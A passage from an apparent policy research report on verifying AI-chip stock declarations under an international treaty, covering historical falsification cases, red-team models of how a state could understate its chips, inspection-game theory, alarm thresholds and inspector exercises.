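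The features that known cases share may be what made them easy to detect. Suppose only half of all falsifications leave a physical trace or involve a foreign seller. If inspectors detect 60% of those and 5% of the others, about 92% of the detected cases will involve a trace or a foreign seller. Anyone who studied only the detected cases would greatly overestimate how often such evidence exists.

Detection times from known cases understate how long a falsification can last, because they leave out those that nobody has found yet. Iraq denied its biological weapons programme for about four years, and scientists published the rise in CFC-11 emissions more than five years after it began. At the recent growth rate of chip sales, if a false declaration went undetected for even five years, nearly all the computing power ever sold would date from that period.

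Kamel's departure from Iraq led to a large release of documents, which investigators could compare with what inspectors already knew. UNSCOM had correctly concluded that Iraq had a biological weapons programme, but it had missed much of the VX programme and Iraq's production of missile engines. This comparison is some of the best evidence available about what inspectors overlook, but it covers only one country and the documents were incomplete, so it can't be used to calculate a general detection rate.

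### How well the cases apply to chips

High-bandwidth memory is a close counterpart to Iraq's growth medium, since few companies make it and every leading AI chip needs it. Suppose a state declares 250,000 new chips with eight stacks of memory each, but foreign companies have sold it five million stacks. The declared chips account for two million of these. The other three million could be in storage, in up to 375,000 undeclared chips, or in chips that failed during packaging. An inspector could count and seal the stored stacks, much as UNSCOM monitored the 22 tonnes of growth medium it found.

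The comparison would have to be much more precise than it was in Iraq, where one year's imports were about 195 times the declared annual need. Five million stacks would yield 562,500 finished chips if 10% failed in packaging and 437,500 if 30% failed, so uncertainty about the failure rate alone could hide 125,000 chips. The error that followed in Iraq could also happen here, because missing stacks would not prove that hidden chips exist. A treaty could reduce this risk by requiring factories to keep failed packages until an inspector has counted them.

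Foreign sales records would also miss any memory that the state made for itself, just as they missed Iraq's home-built missiles.

Serial numbers and manufacturing dates on chips can help estimate how many were made. *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (Ruggles and Brodie, 1947) describes how Allied statisticians used serial numbers on captured equipment to estimate that Germany was making 327 tanks a month in August 1942. German records later showed 342, while conventional intelligence estimates had been about 1,550. Serial numbers are weaker evidence than the radioactive decay of North Korea's plutonium, because a chipmaker can assign them at random, whereas North Korea could not change the decay rate.

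Chips release no gas that could be measured as CFC-11 was, but an inspector could compare the number of chips made worldwide with the sum of all declarations. If factories had made 20 million chips and states' declared stocks and verified retirements added up to 18.5 million, 1.5 million would be missing. Like the first CFC-11 study, this comparison would show that something was wrong but not where. It would also miss chips made in a secret factory, whereas air measurements can detect such a factory's emissions.

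The fish-catch method is the least useful for a treaty that limits chips. It detects implausibly high figures, but a state hiding chips would report a low one. Using packaging capacity or memory supply to calculate the most chips a state could have made has the same weakness, because a state that could have made a million chips may truthfully report making half as many. Both methods would be more useful if a treaty set each state's limit as a percentage of its opening declaration. A state with one million chips that declared 1.2 million could then keep 600,000 after a 50% cut instead of 500,000, so an inspector would have to look for overstatement too.

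## Red-team models of coordinated falsification

An inspector can use a red team to estimate in advance how many chips a falsifying state could hide. The red team, which can be people or a computer model, plays the state, and the inspector works out how far it could lower the chip count before the inspector's tests would probably catch it.

*An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, by Burr, Bonner and colleagues, notes that international nuclear inspectors allow for a plant altering its records to hide a diversion, while a country's domestic controls do not. A chip inspector who borrowed methods from a domestic regulator would therefore have to adapt them to allow for falsified records.

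The red team needs to know which numbers the state could change and by how much. It doesn't need to work out how to forge the records, so it can do its work without producing instructions for cheating.

### The procedure

1. List every channel, with its standard error and the quantities it measures.
2. Group the channels by who controls them, not by method. Factory records and customs data use different methods, but a single government may be able to alter both.
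3. Give the red team a control set (the channels it may alter), an aim, such as making the stock look as small as possible, and a limit on the risk of detection it will accept.
4. Calculate the largest understatement that stays within this limit.
5. Spend the next unit of inspection effort where it reduces that figure most, then repeat the calculation.

The red team should know the inspector's test, because a real state could probably learn or guess it. The team should also be able to alter every data channel that the declaring state controls. Matching changes to those channels can't be detected from those channels alone, so how much the state can hide is limited only by the channels it doesn't control.

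### One uncontrolled channel

Suppose the inspector has one uncontrolled channel with standard error σ and compares its estimate with the declaration. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, the inspector raises an alarm when the estimate is more than 1.645σ above the declaration. If the state hides *u* chips, then

chance of detection = Φ(*u*/σ − 1.645)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. Avenhaus and Nakicenovic (1975), in *Material Accountability and Its Verification*, used the same formula for missing nuclear material.

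A violator who accepts a 20% risk can increase *u* until the value in brackets reaches −0.842, because 20% of the distribution lies below that point. The largest understatement is therefore

*u* = (1.645 − 0.842)σ ≈ 0.80σ

This is 161,000 chips if the standard error is 200,000, and 64,000 if it is 80,000. The answer depends heavily on how much risk the violator accepts:

| Accepted risk of detection | Largest understatement, error of 200,000 | Largest understatement, error of 80,000 |
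|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 73,000 | 29,000 |
| 20% | 161,000 | 64,000 |
| 50% | 329,000 | 132,000 |
| 80% | 497,000 | 199,000 |

The first row is zero because even an honest state has a 5% chance of setting off the alarm, so a violator that accepts no more than a 5% risk can't hide anything.

### Two channels, one of them captured

A second uncontrolled channel should reduce the understatement. If both channels have a standard error of 200,000 chips and their errors are independent, their average has a standard error of about 141,000, and the largest understatement falls from 161,000 chips to 114,000. If the errors have a correlation of 0.2, the largest understatement falls only to 124,000.

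If the state controls one of the two channels but the inspector still trusts it, the red team makes that channel repeat the declared figure. This halves the average gap that the inspector sees and raises the largest understatement to 297,000, a worse result for the inspector than using only one channel.

The captured channel can help the state hide even more chips by reporting a figure below the declaration. If the state has 1,000,000 chips and declares 800,000, an accurate channel reports 1,000,000, but a captured channel can report 600,000 and bring the average to exactly 800,000. If an inspector looked only at the average, there would be no limit on how many chips the state could hide.

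Testing each channel separately prevents this, because a low figure in one can't cancel a high figure in the other. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, the inspector has to raise each channel's threshold to about 1.95 standard errors. The table compares the two approaches, assuming the captured channel's figure matches the declared one.

| Uncontrolled channels | Largest understatement, error of 200,000 | Largest understatement, error of 80,000 |
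|---|---|---|
| One | 161,000 | 64,000 |
| Two, averaged | 114,000 | 45,000 |
| Two, tested separately | 141,000 | 56,000 |
| Two, averaged, one captured | 297,000 | 119,000 |
| Two, tested separately, one captured | 223,000 | 89,000 |

With the less precise channels, averaging lowers the figure by 27,000 chips if neither channel has been captured and raises it by 74,000 if one has. If the inspector discovers the capture and drops that channel, the figure returns to 161,000. An inspector who seriously doubts either channel should test them separately.

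### Dropping one controller at a time

The inspector usually won't know which outside source the state might capture, so the red team should produce a table that leaves out each controller in turn. Here is an invented example with four channels and three controllers:

- Taiwan controls a foundry's production records, with a standard error of 80,000 chips, and customs records, with an error of 120,000.
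- South Korea controls memory sales records, with an error of 120,000.
- The inspector controls satellite images, with an error of 200,000.

The inspector weights the remaining channels by their precision. The errors are independent, the false-alarm rate is 5%, and the violator accepts a 20% risk.

| Data left out | Largest understatement |
|---|---|
| None | 45,000 |
| Everything from Taiwan | 83,000 |
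| Everything from South Korea | 51,000 |
| The inspector's satellite images | 47,000 |

If the inspector left out one channel at a time, the worst result would be 63,000, from losing the foundry records. But a government that could alter those records might also be able to alter the customs records, so the result with channels grouped by controller, 83,000, is the better figure to plan for.

The table also implies that the inspector should put the next unit of effort into the memory records, even though they aren't the best channel. Suppose that effort could halve the error of any one channel. If all the channels are sound, improving the foundry records helps most, cutting the understatement from 45,000 to 29,000. But it leaves the worst case at 83,000, because Taiwan's data could be false. Halving the error of the memory records cuts the worst case to 51,000, compared with 62,000 for the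 satellite images.

Baker and colleagues similarly argue that a violator needs to defeat only one of a verification system's separate goals and will choose the one with the lowest chance of detection. The whole system therefore detects violations about as well as its weakest part. They leave out the possibility of spreading a violation over several goals.

An inspector who ran all four tests in the table would need a stricter threshold for each, which would raise all four figures somewhat.

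### The inspector moves first

The red-team calculation is a simple inspection game, a type of model that game theorists have applied to arms control since the early 1960s. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, gives a version with three outcomes for the state. It gets nothing if it complies, gains *d* if it cheats undetected, and loses *b* if the inspector catches it. If *p* is the chance of detection, cheating doesn't pay when

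*pb* > (1 − *p*)*d*, or equivalently *p* > *d*/(*b* + *d*)

The inspector needs a detection chance above 50% if the penalty equals the gain, but 20% is enough if the penalty is four times the gain. The 20% limit in the examples above therefore fits a state that would lose four times as much if caught as it would gain if it succeeded.

If the state always complied, checking it would bring the inspector only false alarms, so the inspector would be tempted to stop. But if the inspector stopped, the state would be tempted to cheat. In Avenhaus's model, the state therefore cheats some of the time.

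The inspector can avoid this by announcing a test beforehand and committing to use it. The state then compares its payoffs from complying and cheating under that test, and complies if the test is sensitive enough. The inspector's best choice is the lowest false-alarm rate that still deters cheating.

Suppose an inspector wants to deter a state from hiding 100,000 chips, and the penalty is four times the gain. This example ignores the harm false alarms do to the state. If the data channel the state doesn't control has a standard error of 200,000 chips, the inspector must accept a false-alarm rate of about 9%. With a standard error of 80,000, the rate can be as low as 1.8%.

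*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes this kind of leadership as a natural fit for inspections, and *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) applies it to inspections that take place over time. The commitment has to be credible, which may be hard for a government that wants good relations with the state it is inspecting. An inspector who announces the test can publish the alarm threshold and still choose sites at random.

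### Where the state hides the difference

Avenhaus and Nakicenovic let the operator combine the two ways of hiding a diversion described earlier, measurement error and falsified data. They assume the operator will choose the mixture least likely to be detected, since the inspector doesn't know which one it will be. The inspector then sets the tests to make that lowest chance of detection as high as possible. They call the result the "guaranteed probability of detection", because any other choice by the operator would make detection more likely.

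The violator in the chip example falsifies the controlled channels to match its declaration and relies on the uncontrolled channel's measurement error to hide the rest. Better data from the controlled channels therefore don't lower the 161,000-chip figure at all.

The state must also decide whether to change many records slightly or a few records a lot. *Sampling for the Verification of Materials Balances* (Avenhaus, Beedgen and Goeres, 1983) studied this choice using the inventory of a West German fuel plant whose inspectors had a fixed budget. When the chance of detection was below 50%, the operator did best by changing every record slightly. Above 50%, the operator did better by making large changes to a few records, in the hope that the inspectors wouldn't select them.

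A violator who accepts only a 20% risk is well below the switching point. If the result carries over to chips, an inspector facing such a cautious state should expect small understatements at many sites. Precise counts would then be more useful than many rough ones. A state in a crisis might accept more risk, and the inspector would then need to visit more sites.

*Effort Bounded Inspections*, a 2022 paper by Avenhaus, Canty and Krieger in the nuclear safeguards journal *ESARDA Bulletin*, models how to divide a fixed inspection budget among several facilities. The model assumes that the operator cheats at one facility at most, to keep the number of people involved small. If the budget is large enough, the inspector gives every facility enough attention to make cheating there unprofitable. If it isn't, the inspector concentrates on the facilities where cheating is most attractive and may leave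 the others unchecked.

One example involves stores of spent nuclear fuel, where an inspector who checks an item always notices if it is a dummy. If the penalty is four times the gain, the inspector needs to check 20% of the items in each store to deter a violation that requires only one item. If a violation requires two, checking about 11% is enough, because the inspector has two chances to find a dummy. A chip violation would involve thousands of items, so small samples could deter it, but only among chips on the inspector's list.

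### States that don't want to be caught

The limit on accepted risk assumes that the state cares about exposure. Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries* formally models such an opponent as a covert adversary, a party that may cheat in any way but does not want to be caught. Aumann and Lindell think this describes many companies and governments, which can't tolerate the embarrassment and loss of reputation.

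Aumann and Lindell's security standard uses a number called the deterrence factor. If it is 0.5, the honest parties have at least a 50% chance of detecting any attempt to cheat. Cheating can still succeed under this standard, but the protocols that meet it can be much more efficient than protocols that stop every attack.

In one protocol, a party sends two encrypted versions of a calculation and the other party opens one at random to check it. This gives a deterrence factor of 0.5, and ten versions raise it to 0.9. A chip inspector could use the same idea by having the state submit detailed records for all its sites before it learns which ones the inspector will check.

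A common rule of thumb is that cheating is deterred when the risk of detection times the penalty exceeds the gain. If the penalty is four times the gain, the risk of detection must be above 25%. Avenhaus's condition lowers this threshold to 20% because his violator gets the gain only if nobody detects the violation. The better rule depends on the treaty. A state that had already trained a forbidden model might keep it after exposure, whereas one that had only stored extra chips might have to give them up.

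Aumann and Lindell measure the chance of detection per attempt to cheat, because a party that cheats 1% of the time can't be caught more than 1% of the time, however good the checks are. Ten years without an alarm are therefore weak evidence about how often the inspector would catch a state that did falsify its data.

Deterrence that usually works can also fail badly. If a 20% chance of detection is just enough to deter a state, a state that cheats anyway will escape detection 80% of the time. A government that feared a single successful violation would want a much higher detection rate than deterrence alone requires.

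Cost limits how much monitoring the parties will accept. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between two countries to pause advanced AI development. In the model, the agreement can last only if each country gains at least as much from the pause as the cost of enough monitoring to make secret development unattractive.

### Trying the tests on people

Field exercises, unlike calculations, can show whether inspectors would apply the test correctly and act on its result. In 1967, the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the Defense Department ran one called FT-34, in which inspectors watched workers dismantle nuclear weapons, some real and some fake. The organisers varied how much the inspectors could see. With more access, the inspectors were better at telling real weapons from fakes, but they also learned more classified information about the real ones.

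The design would suit chip declarations, although the fakes would be sets of numbers. The organisers could simulate 100 honest sets of chip records and 100 that a red team had changed, mix them up and ask inspectors which were fake. If the true detection rate were 20%, the measured rate would typically be within about four percentage points of it. The organisers could then repeat the exercise, giving the inspectors more data, to see how much their judgement improved.

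The exercise should include some honest records with unusual errors, such as a missing quarter or a change of accounting method. Otherwise, inspectors might learn to treat anything odd as falsification and do well in the exercise but badly in practice.

Chip verification needs red-team models of coordinated falsification. *How to Catch a GPU* lists active concealment as under-investigated and doesn't model how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

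### Reporting two intervals

When the inspector analyzes the real data, it should report two intervals for its estimate, one assuming that the party did not falsify the data it controls and one assuming the worst coordinated falsification. It should also state how large a violation would have to be to matter. A single interval would hide the main uncertainty, which is whether the party falsified the data.

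In the earlier example, a state with 1,000,000 chips declared 800,000 and falsified three channels to match. The one uncontrolled channel gave an estimate of 1,000,000 with a standard error of 200,000. The inspector's report would contain these figures:

| Assumption | Channels used | Estimate | 95% interval | Most chips hidden, at the top of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest data | All four | 821,000 | 693,000 to 950,000 | 150,000 |
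| Worst falsification | The uncontrolled one | 1,000,000 | 608,000 to 1,392,000 | 592,000 |

Suppose the treaty parties have agreed that 250,000 hidden chips would matter. The inspector can rule out a violation of that size if the data are genuine, but not if the state has falsified everything it controls. In that case, the declaration fits the evidence, but the inspector hasn't verified it to the agreed standard.

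A more precise uncontrolled channel would change the conclusion. With the same estimate and a standard error of 80,000, the second interval would run from 843,000 to 1,157,000. The declared 800,000 would be below that interval, so the inspector should reject the declaration or ask the state to explain the difference.

The 592,000 in the table is not comparable with the 161,000 that the red team calculated for the same channel. The red team's figure is what a cautious violator would try before anyone has seen the data. The 592,000 is what is still consistent with the data afterwards, given that the violator may have taken a much larger risk and been lucky. The inspector needs the red team's figure to plan inspections and the 592,000 to judge a declaration.

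Governments, not statisticians, have to decide how large a violation must be to matter. For an agreement like MIRI's, a reasonable threshold would be 26,500 H100-equivalents, which could exceed the training limit in about eleven hours. If each chip equals one H100, keeping a cautious violator below that threshold would require an estimate with a standard error of about 33,000 chips, or 3.3% of a stock of 1,000,000. Such an estimate would be far more precise than the satellite estimate for Amazon's chips.

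Inspectors could also find a violation of that size by looking for the building that houses the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* cites evidence that outsiders can detect a facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents, but warns that this number rests on a single analysis. Finding one such facility also doesn't show that inspectors would find every one.

The size of violation that matters can shrink over time. Gan assumes that computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that secretly restarts development makes faster progress the later it begins. In his example, the trailing country would need 12 months to catch up with a halted leader if it restarted as the pause began, but only 5.74 months if it restarted two years later. The other side would have less time to respond, so inspectors would need to detect violations sooner or detect smaller ones. A treaty that also froze chip production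 would slow this change.

### False accusations and missed cheating

A stricter alarm threshold protects honest states but lets a violator hide more. The table shows this trade-off for a state that makes one declaration a year and a violator that accepts a 20% risk.

| False-alarm rate | Largest understatement, error of 200,000 | Largest understatement, error of 80,000 | Chance of a false alarm within ten honest years |
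|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 297,000 | 119,000 | 10% |
| 5% | 161,000 | 64,000 | 40% |
| 10% | 88,000 | 35,000 | 65% |

Burr and colleagues report that nuclear inspectors usually set their alarm threshold at two to three standard deviations. Nuclear measurements are precise enough for thresholds this high. But if a chip inspector used the same thresholds with a standard error of 200,000 chips, a cautious violator could hide between 232,000 and 432,000 chips.

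Frequent false alarms can also weaken deterrence. In Avenhaus's model, they make compliance less attractive because they harm even an honest state. An honest state that expects to be accused anyway has less to lose by cheating. The effect is small when the inspector handles false alarms quietly and larger when each one becomes a public crisis.

The best way to ease the trade-off is to investigate an alarm before accusing the state of cheating. Avenhaus and Nakicenovic describe a "second action level", at which inspectors try to find out whether diversion or something else caused a significant difference. A chip treaty could set a sensitive first test and then require further steps, such as a written explanation, access to underlying records and a site visit. If the first test has a 10% false-alarm rate and an independent second test has a 5% rate, an honest state would fail both only 0.5%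 of the time.

The second test also misses some violators, so it has to be more precise than the first. It must use new data from a channel the state doesn't control, or the state could alter the documents it hands over to match its other falsified data. The parties should agree on the steps and deadlines in advance, because a state under suspicion has an incentive to argue about procedure.

Whether a false alarm is worse than missed cheating depends on how the parties would respond to an alarm. If an alarm leads only to a site visit, a 10% false-alarm rate may be acceptable. If it would end the treaty and restart a race, both sides might prefer to miss some cheating, as long as the amount they could miss is too small to matter.

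### Falsifications that nobody imagined

Red teams can test only the tricks they think of. The calculation above is less limited in this way than brainstorming, because it covers every possible change to the numbers in the control set, including combinations that nobody on the team considered. With the table of controllers, the team can also ask what would follow if a state captured a foreign foundry's records, without having to imagine how it might do so.

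But the calculation will give the wrong answer if the state controls a channel that the inspector thought was safe, if the stock equation omits a secret factory, or if the standard errors are too small. A red team that shares the inspector's assumptions will probably make the same mistakes.

Nuclear researchers have tried to make the search for missing assumptions more systematic. In Sanborn's *A Method for Assessing Safeguards Effectiveness*, in the *Journal of Nuclear Materials Management* (2015), the analyst first writes out a proof that the safeguards would detect cheating, then checks each statement for ways the violation could happen without the expected alarm. For chips, one statement might be that an understated production figure will differ from the foundry's records. The red team would then have to list every condition under which production was understated but the figure still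 matched the records.

Sanborn gives an example of two nuclear plants whose material balances both close even though material is missing. The inspectors measured everything correctly, but they took the two inventories five months apart, and the proof relied on an unstated assumption that the gap didn't matter. Taking both inventories at the same time would have solved the problem, so a chip inspector should ask for all sites to be counted on the same date.

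In the same issue, Listner, Niemeyer and colleagues describe a program that lists the routes by which a state could obtain nuclear weapons material. For an invented state with a large nuclear industry, it found 2,060 plausible routes. The researchers selected 21 and set a detection target for each, from 90% for the most attractive to 64% for the longest. But the results depended heavily on the chance of detecting secret facilities, which nobody can reliably estimate.

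It also helps to choose red-team members who think differently from the inspector. People who have worked in chip factories, customs services or auditing will notice different gaps, and experts from a rival state have the strongest motive to find them. The inspector should rerun the calculation whenever a real case reveals a new weakness, as the Megaspeed case did for vendor audits.

The red team's detailed findings could help a violator, so the inspector has to decide how much to publish. The alarm rule needs to be public so that the state can respond to it, and the largest understatement should be public so that governments know how much protection the treaty gives them. The list of the easiest channels to capture can stay confidential until the inspector has strengthened those channels.
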